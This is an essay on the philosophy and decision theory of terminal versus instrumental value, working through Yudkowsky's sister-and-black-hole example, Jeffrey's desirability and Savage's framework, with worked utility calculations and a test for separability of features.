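# Can a terminal value be separated from its consequences?

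## Means, ends and a definition that fails

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something the agent wants for what it leads to. Most people value their family's lives terminally and their car keys instrumentally. The Greek philosophers already drew this distinction, decision theorists build it into their models of rational choice, and artificial intelligence researchers use it to describe the goals a machine may have. The distinction is easier to apply than to define. Almost anything would stop being worth choosing if its consequences were bad enough, so the most obvious definition of a terminal value, something desirable whatever else follows from it, excludes nearly everything people want for its own sake.

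Both the definition and the problem with it appear in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, begins with a shopper who wants chocolate. The supermarket has some and is a short drive away. Driving requires getting into the car, which requires the keys, so the shopper pockets them. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the supermarket. There is no longer any point in driving there, getting into the car or carrying the keys, so the shopper takes the keys back out and phones for a chocolate pizza.

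The shopper wanted the keys, the car and the drive only as a way to get chocolate, so those wants disappeared when the shopper learned that the shop could no longer supply it. The wish for chocolate remained, and the shopper found another way to satisfy it. Yudkowsky complains that people who plan well in practice become confused when they discuss goals in the abstract. He partly blames English, which uses the single verb "want" for both means and ends. A man can want his sister to live and want to give her penicillin, and the grammar doesn't show that the second is a means to the first.

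The sister, in his example, has flesh-eating pneumonia. To distinguish the two wants, he first proposes that instrumental values are desirable strictly conditional on their anticipated consequences, while terminal values are desirable without conditioning on other consequences. The penicillin fits this definition well. He wants to give it because he expects it to cure her, and if he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. The word "anticipated" matters because instrumental value depends on belief. A man who came to think that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to inject it, even if he cared about his sister as much as before. But his wish to save her life seems to have nothing to do with what he expects to happen afterwards.

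### The black hole

Yudkowsky raises the counterexample himself. If saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would cry for a while, but he would not give her the penicillin.

Combined with the definitions, this admission has the awkward implication that her survival is not a terminal value. A terminal value has to be desirable whatever its consequences, and her survival is desirable only if no black hole follows. Because its desirability depends on anticipated consequences, her survival appears to meet the definition of an instrumental value, like the car keys.

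Yudkowsky thinks this absurd and appeals to common sense, asking whether the brother is trying to save his sister's life *only because* he believes that a black hole will not consume the Earth afterwards. Nobody at a sickbed acts for that reason. More can be said for Yudkowsky's view. If penicillin did not cure anything, the brother would have no reason to want it and could throw it away without regret. If the black hole came with his sister's recovery, he would still have a reason to want her to live, which is why he cries. The penicillin therefore gets its value from the cure, whereas the absence of black holes only limits what he would accept to save his sister and is not the source of her life's value.

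The sister lives on the Earth, so the black hole would presumably swallow her too, and he might refuse only because he cannot get what he wants. Suppose instead that saving her would somehow set off an earthquake that kills a million strangers on another continent, and that she would then live to ninety. Many people would still refuse to save her, and those who would save her can imagine a larger number of strangers. Gaining knowledge, freedom or happiness can also have consequences that a decent person would refuse to accept. Under the first definition, a thing is a terminal value only for someone who would accept any consequence to have it. Only fanatics would then have terminal values, which is not what everybody else means by the term.

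*From an Axiological Standpoint*, by Miles Tucker, examines several accounts of "final value", philosophers' usual name for terminal value. One account, which is close to this definition, says that a thing has final value when it is good regardless of what it brings about. Tucker then restates the idea using the pleasure a boy takes in his blanket on a cold day, which has value, but not *only* because of what it brings about. The two versions are not equivalent, because the sister's survival fits only the second. It is not worth choosing regardless of what it brings about, yet its value plainly does not come only from its effects.

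The gap arises because "desirable" can mean either that a thing is worth choosing, all told, or that it counts in favour of a choice. The second meaning is the older one in this debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) traces it to Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates maintains that the pleasures of food, drink and sex seem evil only because they end in pain and deprive us of later pleasures. He concludes that pleasure as such is good regardless of its consequences. A person can agree with him and still refuse more food because of what would follow. The black hole refutes Yudkowsky's definition if "desirable" means worth choosing, but not if it means counting in favour of a choice. In the second case, we would still need to explain how much the sister's survival counts, and whether that amount depends on what else is true.

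### Why there have to be ends

One could also accept the verdict that nothing is a terminal value and that people want everything for the sake of something else. Aristotle argues against this in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He holds that if we chose everything this way, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a longer version in the form of a conversation. Someone asks why it is good to help others in time of need, and the answer is that it is good that their needs be satisfied. Asked why that is good, the other speaker says that it brings them pleasure. If the questions continue, the answer must eventually be that something is just good. If every good thing owed its goodness to another, nothing would explain why there was any goodness at all. So there must be something whose goodness does not derive from the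 goodness of anything else.

The argument does not show that every chain stops at the same place, and although Aristotle is looking for a single chief good, he allows at one point that there may be more than one end. It also does not identify where a chain stops: one person stops at the satisfaction of needs, and another goes on to pleasure. Some philosophers reject the argument altogether. The American pragmatist John Dewey held that what is an end in one context is a means in another. Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is derivative, partly on the ground that if anything did have value in its own right, we could never know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a thing may have such value even if we cannot know that it does. That is correct, and it defends the concept, but it gives a follower of Beardsley no new reason to think that the chain must stop.

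A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a similar doubt using chess. A chess program looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards. Unless the game is over, those positions are terminal only in the sense that the program stops calculating there. For humans the game never ends, so the commenter wondered whether a "terminal value" is just the point where a person stops working out consequences. Another commenter replied that a chess player's terminal values are wins, losses and draws, wherever the search stops, because terminal values depend on what the agent prefers. This seems the better view. People do often stop early, and they may then treat a means as an end. In an example from the wiki page *Terminal Value* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a student's end is getting a job and good grades are the means. He presumably wants the job for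 some further reason, which makes it a poor candidate for a terminal value but isn't evidence that he has no terminal values.

If the regress argument is right, the first definition must be wrong, because people do have ends and hardly any of those ends pass its test. The argument also concerns where a thing's value comes from, while the definition concerns whether the thing remains worth choosing whatever its consequences. A sister's life may be valuable in itself, and yet the consequences of saving her may be too bad in a particular case. Aristotle seems to have been comfortable with this. He remarks that courage has ruined some men, and a few pages later he counts every virtue among the things we choose for themselves, since we would still choose each of them "if nothing resulted from them". This is a much weaker requirement than choosing them whatever resulted, and the sister's survival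 easily meets it.

### Words for the same thing, and for different things

Yudkowsky uses "terminal value" to mean the value that something has for its own sake. Most philosophers call this final value, and Yudkowsky called it a "supergoal" in his earlier writings, according to the Alignment Forum page. Instrumental value is the value that something has because of what it leads to, and there is little disagreement about that term.

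The term "intrinsic value" causes most of the confusion. Many authors use it for terminal value. Others reserve it for value that depends only on a thing's own internal properties, which is how *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) defines it, following the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. Christine Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) is the usual reference for keeping the two senses apart. It contrasts intrinsic with extrinsic value and final with instrumental value, which leaves it a further question whether everything valuable for its own sake is valuable because of its internal properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that "final" is the more suitable word for the value something has for its own sake, but keeps "intrinsic" out of respect for tradition. The narrower sense of "intrinsic" is more useful here because it keeps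 the word distinct from "terminal".

Tucker has a good objection to defining terminal value simply as value that is not instrumental. Because the definition is purely negative, it includes whatever it does not expressly exclude, such as the sense in which someone is a good tennis player or something is a good automobile. It also makes it circular to explain instrumental value in terms of terminal value. Tucker prefers the account on which a thing's value is ultimate when it is not explained by the value of something else, which is the property the regress argument was meant to identify.

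### Outcomes, probabilities and utilities

Decision theory has a cleaner way of separating the two kinds of value than English does, and it needs only a few terms. An *outcome* is one of the ways things may turn out. The *utility* of an outcome is a number that represents how much the agent wants it. The *probability* of an outcome, given an action, is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that outcome is if the agent takes that action. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each utility weighted by its probability:

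EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky works this out for the sister, who either lives, with utility 1, or dies, with utility 0.

| Action | Probability that she lives | Probability that she dies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
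| Withhold penicillin | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 |

So he gives the penicillin. The utilities 1 and 0 are just convenient choices. With 100 and 20 instead, the expected utilities would be 92 and 44, and he would still give the penicillin. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change any choice.

The relative spacing of an agent's utilities can't be changed freely, because it can affect what the agent should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Suppose staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without the umbrella 10. Taking it then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8,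 their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities therefore represent how much more an agent wants one outcome than another, as well as which outcome the agent prefers. They need not measure pleasure or self-interest. They can also represent the preferences of a parent who would rather die than let a child die.

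In the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, outcomes are the objects of non-instrumental preferences and acts are the objects of instrumental ones. The table has this structure. The 0.9 for giving penicillin comes entirely from the outcomes and their probabilities. If the two rows swapped probabilities, it would fall to 0.3, while the utility of the sister's living would remain 1.

But the outcome "sister lives" leaves out the rest of the world. The 1 is the value of her recovery with everything else more or less as usual, and a recovery followed by the end of the Earth would need its own number. Yudkowsky fixes this by assigning utilities only to whole outcomes, including the black hole. J Thomas, commenting on the post, observed that in principle people should consider the entire state of the future universe when setting a terminal value, but in practice they set terminal values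 as if they were independent of everything else. For example, he would assume that his sister was not allergic to penicillin, and he would certainly ignore the traces of the drug that pass through her kidneys and encourage resistant bacteria in the plumbing.

This leaves two questions. The first is whether any definition can identify a single thing, such as a sister's survival, as a terminal value apart from the rest of the outcome in which it occurs. The second is whether, if no definition can do this for every possible outcome, it is enough to have one that works for the outcomes likely enough to be worth considering at the bedside.

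## Giving terminal value only to complete outcomes

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky responds to the black hole by giving up on English and turning to the decision system that recommended the penicillin. The system has only four parts: outcomes, actions, utilities and probabilities. Any terminal or instrumental values in it must be somewhere in those four parts.

Outcomes have utilities, and actions have expected utilities. Yudkowsky compares the two to types in a programming language. A language may keep whole numbers and decimal fractions apart, so that a program stops with an error if it supplies one where the other should be. Utilities and expected utilities are both ordinary numbers, but they measure different things, as wind speeds and temperatures do. In the sister's case, the 1 for her living is a utility and the 0.9 for the injection is an expected utility.

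Yudkowsky applies the distinction to a familiar argument about selfishness. A philosopher claims that people care only about their own states of mind, so a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness of believing that he is well. Someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which will not make her happy. The philosopher answers that she still valued that choice above the others, because of the feeling of importance she attached to it. Yudkowsky calls this a "TYPE ERROR". The original claim was about utilities, and it implied that she would be indifferent between any two futures in which she had the same state of mind. The philosopher's answer is about expected utilities. Every action the system takes has the highest expected utility, so saying that the mother ranked her choice first is trivially true and doesn't show what future she was trying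 to bring about.

One commenter defended the philosopher with a better argument. The mother may expect so much grief and guilt if her son dies that she would rather have no state of mind at all. This is at least the right type of claim, because it concerns the outcomes she is choosing between, and it may be true of some mothers. So the type distinction stops egoists from proving their theory by redescribing whatever people do, but it doesn't refute egoism.

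### The black hole becomes part of the outcome

In Yudkowsky's system, the sister's recovery followed by the destruction of the Earth is a single outcome with very low utility. He describes this as flattening: "Outcomes don't lead to Outcomes, only Actions lead to Outcomes." The brother no longer has to ask whether her survival would still be desirable if a black hole came after it, because an outcome already includes everything later that he would care about.

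The first definition now applies to complete outcomes, which leave open nothing that the agent cares about. A complete outcome is desirable without conditioning on other consequences because no other consequences matter to him. But the definition applies only because Yudkowsky has included the consequences in the thing that has the value. Her survival no longer has its own utility and is instead a feature shared by many of the outcomes that have utilities.

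Instrumental values disappear in the flattened system. Suppose someone throws a rock and knocks an apple off a branch. The throw is the action, the apple on the ground is the outcome, and a probability connects the two. The rock's flight isn't part of the calculation, so it has no value. The shopper's car keys have no value for the same reason.

Adding instrumental values to the utility of an outcome would be a mistake. The blog post *theorizing about desire* (2008) describes a prisoner who wants a hacksaw only in order to escape. If he gets the hacksaw but stays in prison, it's no consolation that he got the hacksaw. If he escapes without one, he isn't frustrated that he never got it. And if he escapes with one, he has no more of what he wanted than if he had escaped without it. If the escape has a utility of 10 and the hacksaw gets another 10 for making it possible, a prisoner who saws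 his way out scores 20 and one who finds the door unlocked scores 10, although both have exactly what they wanted. The wiki page *terminal vs instrumental* on LessWrong, a forum for discussions of rationality, makes the same point about reality as a whole, pictured as a web of events linked by cause and effect. The sum of all the instrumental values in the web is meaningless, because it may count the same value several times.

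### How instrumental value returns

The flattened system is impractical for planning. In a plan with several steps, each action on the list stands for a whole sequence of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each of twenty steps, the system has to evaluate 10^20 sequences. A human planner who sees that a first step would injure him can reject every sequence that starts with it. The flattened system can't do this because it doesn't represent sequences as having beginnings.

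To do better, a planner has to represent how events lead to other events. Suppose it finds a state B that tends to lead to a desired state C, however B comes about. It can then search separately for a way to B and a way from B to C. If B lies halfway through the twenty steps, each search covers 10^10 sequences, and the two together are five billion times smaller than the original search. For Yudkowsky, this reduction in search is the instrumental value of B. For example, being in the car leads to being at the supermarket however one got into the car, so "get into the car" is worth having as a goal.

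The shortcut of storing a value for B works only while the regularity behind it holds. A shopper who wants to get into his car will not tear off the door with a steam shovel, because the damaged car would no longer get him to the chocolate. When the regularity fails, the planner has to discard the stored value and recompute the expected utility. Yudkowsky thinks that people forget this mainly in abstract discussion. They argue, for example, that an agent that wanted only to maximise its genetic fitness would starve unless it also had a terminal value for eating. Yet they don't spend all day opening car doors for fear that, without a terminal value for opening them, they would get stuck outside. A commenter gave a less abstract example from economics, where some people pursue profit as an end in itself rather than for its usefulness.

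Instrumental values depend on beliefs about consequences, and Yudkowsky uses this to distinguish between kinds of moral disagreement. Two people who argue about whether banning guns would raise or lower crime may want the same things and disagree only about the ban's effects. He doubts that the two sides in disputes over female circumcision share a goal and differ only over how to reach it.

Instrumental value is more than an aid to computation, though. An agent with unlimited computing power would need no shortcuts, but penicillin would still be good for curing pneumonia. On the LessWrong wiki page, instrumental value is a property of an event that depends on the event's real or expected future, whether or not anybody uses it for planning. Yudkowsky's system assigns values only to actions and complete outcomes, so it has no number for the sister's having penicillin in her blood or for her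 survival.

### Futures that nobody can survey

Several commenters thought the drawbacks of Yudkowsky's solution were too great. Douglas wrote that an instrumental value concerns an action with an outcome in the foreseeable future, whereas a terminal value "posits all futures". He could ask himself how he wanted things to be, but his idea of the future extended well beyond any scenario he could imagine. Another commenter argued that there are so many slightly different outcomes that nobody can reason about their values, so everything we can reason about is an instrumental value and the distinction is useless. A third accepted the problem and pushed his terminal values indefinitely far into the future, so that only endless chains of causes mattered in themselves. On his view a sister's life would matter only for what it eventually led to, which is a lot to accept for the sake of consistency.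 J Thomas, who had said that in principle one ought to consider the entire future, answered Douglas with the joke about a doctor who tells a patient not to do the thing that hurts.

A more serious reply is that a utility function is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), "simply a convenient way to represent an ordering". If an agent's preferences are consistent enough, some assignment of utilities and probabilities provably fits them, even if the agent has never calculated anything. The *Decision Theory* entry on Encyclopedia.com says that expected utility theory is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not a decision procedure itself. Rational agents only act as if they were maximising expected utility. An agent can also have preferences over a vast number of things without surveying them. Someone who prefers more money to less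 has ranked every possible sum, including sums that nobody has ever thought of.

Complete outcomes are also smaller than the commenters feared. They must settle everything the agent cares about, and they can leave out the rest. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a useful name for them, "concerns", and starts with an agent whose only basic desire is to be free from pain. All the futures in which this agent is free from pain are equally good, and so are all the futures in which he isn't, so he has just two concerns. If he also wants other people to admire him, there are four. Schwarz gives them these utilities:

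| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| Free from pain | 5 | 0 |
| In pain | 1 | −5 |

For such an agent, a complete outcome is a very short description. The brother's complete outcomes would have to include the Earth, but not the number of pebbles on a distant beach.

Neither reply removes the difficulty entirely. A person who cares about thirty independent matters, each of which can go well or badly, has more than a billion complete outcomes to rank, and probably nobody has preferences between all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing a future in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers think rationality doesn't require an agent to have a preference in such cases, as long as he could fill the gaps without contradiction. If he leaves gaps, some complete outcomes have no definite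 utility for him, and more than one utility function fits his preferences.

Another problem is that if the description of an outcome may include anything that matters to the agent, it is hard to find any behaviour that conflicts with the theory. Someone who seems to choose inconsistently may always be distinguishing outcomes that an observer has treated as the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists respond by restricting which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about, while others accept the conclusion and treat expected utility as a way of organising what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires. Both responses still assign utilities to complete outcomes, as Yudkowsky does. But on the second, a utility function describes a person's ends and can't be used to criticise them.

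The blunt commenter's conclusion doesn't follow in any case, because he assumed that whatever isn't a complete outcome must be a means to one. Her recovery is part of the future in which she recovers and the Earth survives, not a means to it.

### Giving values to events as well

Decision theorists disagree about whether anything less than a complete outcome should have a value. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty, distinguishes states, outcomes and acts. States are the features of the world that the agent can't control and is uncertain about. Outcomes, or consequences, are the good or bad things that ultimately matter to the agent. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. The agent has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes, and the value of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted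 by the probabilities of the states.

The sister's case fits this scheme if the states describe how her infection would respond to treatment:

| | Recovers either way (0.3) | Recovers only with penicillin (0.6) | Dies either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | lives | lives | dies |
| Withhold penicillin | lives | dies | dies |

The expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, as before. We couldn't have used "she lives" and "she dies" as the states, because the injection affects whether she lives, and Savage's principles are reasonable only if the acts don't affect the probabilities of the states.

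Savage's theory also needs outcomes that mention everything relevant to their value, since it assumes that an outcome is equally desirable in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a person who is choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so "I drink lemonade" can't be an outcome, but "I drink lemonade in hot weather" can. The black hole has to go into the outcome for the same reason. The trouble is that Savage's proof also requires the agent to have preferences about every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that results in drinking lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. The more complete the outcomes are, the more of these nonsensical acts there will be. (For practical purposes Savage allowed simplified models, which he called small worlds.)

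Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) replaces the three categories with propositions. Whoever applies the theory decides which propositions describe acts, states or consequences, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*. "It will rain", "the brother gives the injection" and "the sister recovers" are all propositions, and each can be more or less probable and more or less desirable. In an exercise in Schwarz's textbook, you want to win the lottery because you want to travel the world. Winning and travelling has a value of 10, winning and staying at home has a value of 0, and you are 90 per cent sure that you would travel if you won. The desirability of winning is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

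Taken all the way down to complete outcomes, the rule is:

V(A) = sum over all complete outcomes w in which A happens of P(w, given A) × U(w)

V(A), the desirability of the event A, is the average utility of the complete outcomes in which A happens, weighted by each outcome's probability given A. The probability of A itself doesn't affect V(A), because an event isn't less desirable just for being unlikely.

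If A is an action, this is Yudkowsky's formula for expected utility. He follows Savage in giving utilities only to outcomes, and Jeffrey in using probabilities that depend on the action. Unlike Jeffrey, he does not apply the formula to events that nobody chooses, such as her recovery or a change in the weather.

A philosopher who commented on Yudkowsky's post had been arguing that only "states" should get values, meaning complete descriptions of the world rather than states in Savage's sense. The opposing philosophers reasoned that, since every proposition has an expected value, we may as well call this the value of the proposition. The commenter thought this was exactly the type error Yudkowsky had described, because it uses an expected utility as a utility.

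There is certainly something mixed about desirability. Schwarz shows that if an agent's desirabilities obey Jeffrey's rule, we can work out the agent's beliefs from them. The probability of A is

P(A) = (V(A or not A) − V(not A)) / (V(A) − V(not A))

provided that V(A) and V(not A) differ. Suppose that her survival has a desirability of 1 for the brother and her death 0, and that the prospect of whichever of the two happens has a desirability of 0.9. He must then be 90 per cent sure that she will live. Nobody could extract a belief from the utilities of complete outcomes in this way, since any set of beliefs is compatible with any set of utilities. Schwarz connects this with David Hume's view that our basic desires are independent of our beliefs. Hume's view holds for the utilities of complete outcomes and fails for the desirabilities of events.

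But Jeffrey has a good reason to want values for events. People hope that it won't rain and that their friends are happy, and they rarely have attitudes towards complete histories of the world. In Jeffrey's theory, the ways an event may come about needn't be complete either, because each can be an uncertain prospect with its own desirability. The standard proof for his theory even assumes that every proposition divides into narrower ones, for instance by how some coin would land if tossed. Outcomes can still be complete in the sense used here, since an agent who doesn't care about the coin will give both halves the same value. V and U are equal where nothing relevant remains open. V(A) is misleading only if someone takes it to measure how much the agent wants A for its own sake, and the commenter is right to object to that.

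Jeffrey's theory also has drawbacks. In Savage's theory, an agent's preferences determine a unique set of probabilities, but in Jeffrey's they don't. Jeffrey also treats acts as propositions, so they have probabilities too, and the agent seems to look at his own choices from the outside. Isaac Levi objected that probabilities of one's own acts can't be sensibly interpreted. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Decision Theory*). This dispute doesn't affect the sister's case, since neither she nor her brother can simply choose her recovery.

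### A worked example

Now that her survival has a number of its own, we can calculate what the black hole does to it. Let the utilities be:

| Complete outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Sister saved, Earth intact | 1 |
| Sister dead, Earth intact | 0 |
| Earth destroyed | −1000 |

Let p be the probability that the Earth is destroyed, given that she is saved. The desirability of her being saved is

V(saved) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1000) = 1 − 1001p

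If the black hole is impossible, p is 0 and V(saved) is 1. If p is one in ten thousand, V(saved) is still about 0.9. It reaches 0 when p is 1/1001 and is negative above that. At one in a hundred, it is −9.01. Only the brother's beliefs change across these cases, since the three utilities in the table stay the same and he loves his sister no less.

His decision changes at the same point. Suppose that the Earth is safe if she dies, and that p is the same whether she recovers with penicillin or without it. The expected utility is then 0.9 × (1 − 1001p) if he gives the drug and 0.3 × (1 − 1001p) if he withholds it, so he should give it if p is below 1/1001. If p is 0.01, the expected utility is about −8.1 with the drug and −2.7 without it, so he should withhold it and hope that she doesn't recover on her own.

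The negative sign matters only because 0 is the utility of the alternative, her death on an intact Earth. Suppose instead that the black hole is equally likely whether she lives or dies. If its probability is one half, the desirability of her being saved is −499.5 and that of her dying is −500. Both are terrible, but he should still give her the penicillin. If the probability is p, the difference between the two is 1 − p, which is positive unless the destruction of the Earth is certain. So a possible catastrophe counts against saving her only if it is more likely when she lives than when she dies.

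The claim that no utility has changed also assumes that the scale stays fixed. Jeffrey liked to put the zero at the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "either it will rain or it won't", so that good news has a positive value and bad news a negative one. But new information changes what the agent expects, so keeping the zero there means renumbering the complete outcomes each time. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, points out that we can keep the utilities fixed or keep the zero at that proposition, but not both. He compares this to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and advises against switching scales partway through.

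V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, so it can be low even if A does no harm. Suppose a laboratory accident is about to create a black hole and has also released a gas that cures pneumonia. The sister's sudden recovery would be evidence that the Earth was doomed, so its desirability would be low, even though it would not cause the disaster and preventing it would save nobody. Causal decision theorists therefore distinguish desirability from choiceworthiness, which replaces the ordinary conditional probability with the probability that an outcome would come about if A did. Schwarz notes that both measures start from the same values for complete outcomes. In Yudkowsky's story, the two measures agree because saving the sister would *cause* the black hole.

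### Why no ordinary event passes

The result doesn't depend on the arbitrary utilities in the example. Read strictly, the first definition requires a terminal value to be equally valuable whatever we expect to accompany or follow it. In Jeffrey's terms, V(A) must stay the same however we shift probability among the complete outcomes in which A happens, which is possible only if all these outcomes have equal utility.

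The proof assumes, for simplicity, that A happens in only finitely many complete outcomes. If these all have the same utility c, any weighted average of their utilities is also c, since the weights add up to 1. Shifting probability among them therefore cannot change V(A).

Now suppose that they don't all have the same utility. Pick one that has some positive probability, given A, and call it w. At least one other outcome in which A happens must differ from w in utility. Call it v. Move a small amount of probability, e, from w to v, and leave all the other probabilities as they are. The average loses e × U(w) and gains e × U(v), so V(A) changes by

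e × (U(v) − U(w))

This can't be zero, because e is positive and the two utilities differ. So some shift of probability changes V(A), whatever the probabilities were to start with.

In the sister's case, moving one hundredth of the probability from "saved, Earth intact" to "Earth destroyed" changes V(saved) by 0.01 × (−1000 − 1) = −10.01, from 1 to −9.01. Some shifts make no difference because they move probability between equally good outcomes or their effects cancel out, but the strict definition has to hold for every shift. The proof also works for choiceworthiness, which is an average of the same utilities with different weights.

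Schwarz says that an event has uniform utility if the agent does not care how it comes about. The proof shows that only such events satisfy the strict definition. Complete outcomes have uniform utility, but "my sister lives" has it only for someone who cares only whether she lives. One of Schwarz's exercises describes a man whose only basic desire is that a certain person in India be happy. He does not care what happens to the Earth, except as it affects her. The first definition seemed to favour such fanatics, and the proof explains why. Once an agent also cares about something else that can vary while the event stays the same, the event no longer has uniform utility. In the table with pain and admiration, for example, being free from pain is worth 5 or 0 depending on what other people think.

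### Depending on beliefs and being a means

So if an event leaves open something the agent cares about, the overall value of bringing it about depends on what the agent believes will go with it. It doesn't follow that the brother wants his sister to live for the sake of something else.

Jeffrey's formula applies in the same way to means and to ends. You want to win the lottery in order to travel, and the desirability of winning falls from 9 to 1 if your confidence that you would travel falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The brother wants his sister to live for her own sake, and the desirability of her survival falls if the black hole becomes more likely. Desirability varies with belief in both cases, although the motives differ, so we can't infer the motive from that variation.

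Schwarz divides desires into basic and derived ones, and he notes that a derived desire need not be instrumental. Suppose you would be happy to have a picnic in either of two parks. Your desire that the picnic take place in one park or the other is derived, because its strength depends on how much you like each park and how likely you think each is. But having the picnic in one park or the other is a less specific description of having it in the first park, not a means to it. "My sister is saved" is likewise a less specific description of the complete outcomes in which she is saved. Its desirability is an average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so it is derived from them even though her being saved is not a means to them.

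A desire can reverse while the agent's ends stay the same. In another of Schwarz's exercises, you want to be invited to a party until you hear that Bob will be there, and you want it again when you hear about the free beer. You needn't have changed your mind about Bob or beer. Likewise, the person who wants to be free from pain and to be admired would rather be in pain if he became certain that people admire him only when he suffers. Being in pain would then have a desirability of 1, and being free from pain a desirability of 0. He would still dislike pain for its own sake, since he is better off without it whether or not he is admired, by 4 points in one case and 5 in the other.

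The brother's utilities have the same feature. If the Earth is intact, his sister's survival raises the utility of the outcome from 0 to 1. Adding to the outcome's description whether she had penicillin doesn't change its utility, as long as her recovery and everything else stay the same. This difference between the sister and the drug is in the utilities themselves, so changing the probability of a black hole doesn't affect it.

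## When the value of a whole divides among its parts

The brother assigns a utility of 1 to his sister's survival on an intact Earth, but this doesn't show whether her survival would add the same amount to other outcomes. If it would, he can state what her life is worth without describing everything that accompanies it, even though the overall desirability of saving her depends on his beliefs. If it wouldn't, any figure he gives for her life holds only in the circumstances for which he stated it. To decide which is true, we have to look more closely at how a terrible consequence affects the value of the event that leads to it.

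### Outweighing, undoing and altering

A consequence may *outweigh* the event. In the earthquake case, saving the sister kills a million strangers, and she then lives to ninety. Her life is as long and as happy as it would have been without the earthquake, and the brother has the same reason to want it. He refuses to save her because a million deaths are worse than her life is good.

The black hole *undoes* the event, because it would swallow the sister too. There is no long life for the disaster to outweigh.

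A consequence may also *alter* what the event is worth. Suppose the sister survives the pneumonia but never regains consciousness. She lives for decades without pain, so nothing in her condition counts as an evil to set against her survival. Yet many people would say that being alive is now worth little or nothing to her. But if the brother wanted all along for her to live a conscious life, the coma undoes the event he wanted rather than altering its worth. So whether a consequence alters or undoes the event depends partly on how he describes his end, and a more careful description will sometimes turn an alteration into an undoing.

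Only alteration, where circumstances change how much an event adds to the total, threatens the idea that the event has a value of its own. If her survival adds 1 in some circumstances and nothing in others, it has no single value. An outweighed good still adds its full value, and an event that never happens has nothing to add.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm drew a similar contrast in a 1968 address, *The Defeat of Good and Evil*. Something good may merely balance off an evil, as when one man's pleasure makes up for another's pain. In that case the pleasure alone would be better than the two together. But sometimes a larger whole *defeats* the evil. On Chisholm's definition, if a whole that isn't bad defeats an evil, then no part of the whole is better than the whole, so keeping only the good part wouldn't improve matters.

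A good can also be balanced off or defeated. The state of affairs in which the sister lives and a million strangers die in the earthquake is very bad, but one of its parts, the death of the million, is worse still. Her survival makes the whole a little less bad, so its goodness is only balanced off. The case is different when a man enjoys the thought of a rival's suffering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franz Brentano, an Austrian philosopher who influenced Chisholm, condemned such malicious pleasure although he held that pleasure as such is good. The man's being pleased is good, and his merely thinking of the suffering is neither good nor bad. If his taking pleasure in the thought is nevertheless bad, the whole has defeated the goodness of the pleasure, because it has no bad part that could outweigh it.

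### A test for separability

Decision theorists can state precisely when a value survives in this way. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, Peter Fishburn (1965) was interested in procedures for rating people or products, which typically score each candidate on several criteria and combine the scores. Most of these procedures are valid only if the criteria are independent, which their users often assumed without saying so. Fishburn defined independence through preferences between gambles. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa use the same kind of test in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard textbook on choices with several aims.

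Take two features of an outcome. The first can be a or a', and the second can be b or b'. One gamble on a fair coin yields (a, b) if the coin lands heads and (a', b') if it lands tails. Another yields (a, b') on heads and (a', b) on tails. Both gambles give an even chance of a and a', and an even chance of b and b'. They differ only in which values come together. An agent who cares about each feature separately must therefore be indifferent between the gambles:

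½U(a, b) + ½U(a', b') = ½U(a, b') + ½U(a', b)

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

U(a, b) − U(a', b) = U(a, b') − U(a', b')

The left side is the difference in value from having a instead of a' when the second feature is b. The right side is the same difference when the second feature is b'. Separability means that the two sides are equal for every choice of a, a', b and b', so the first feature contributes the same amount whatever the second one is.

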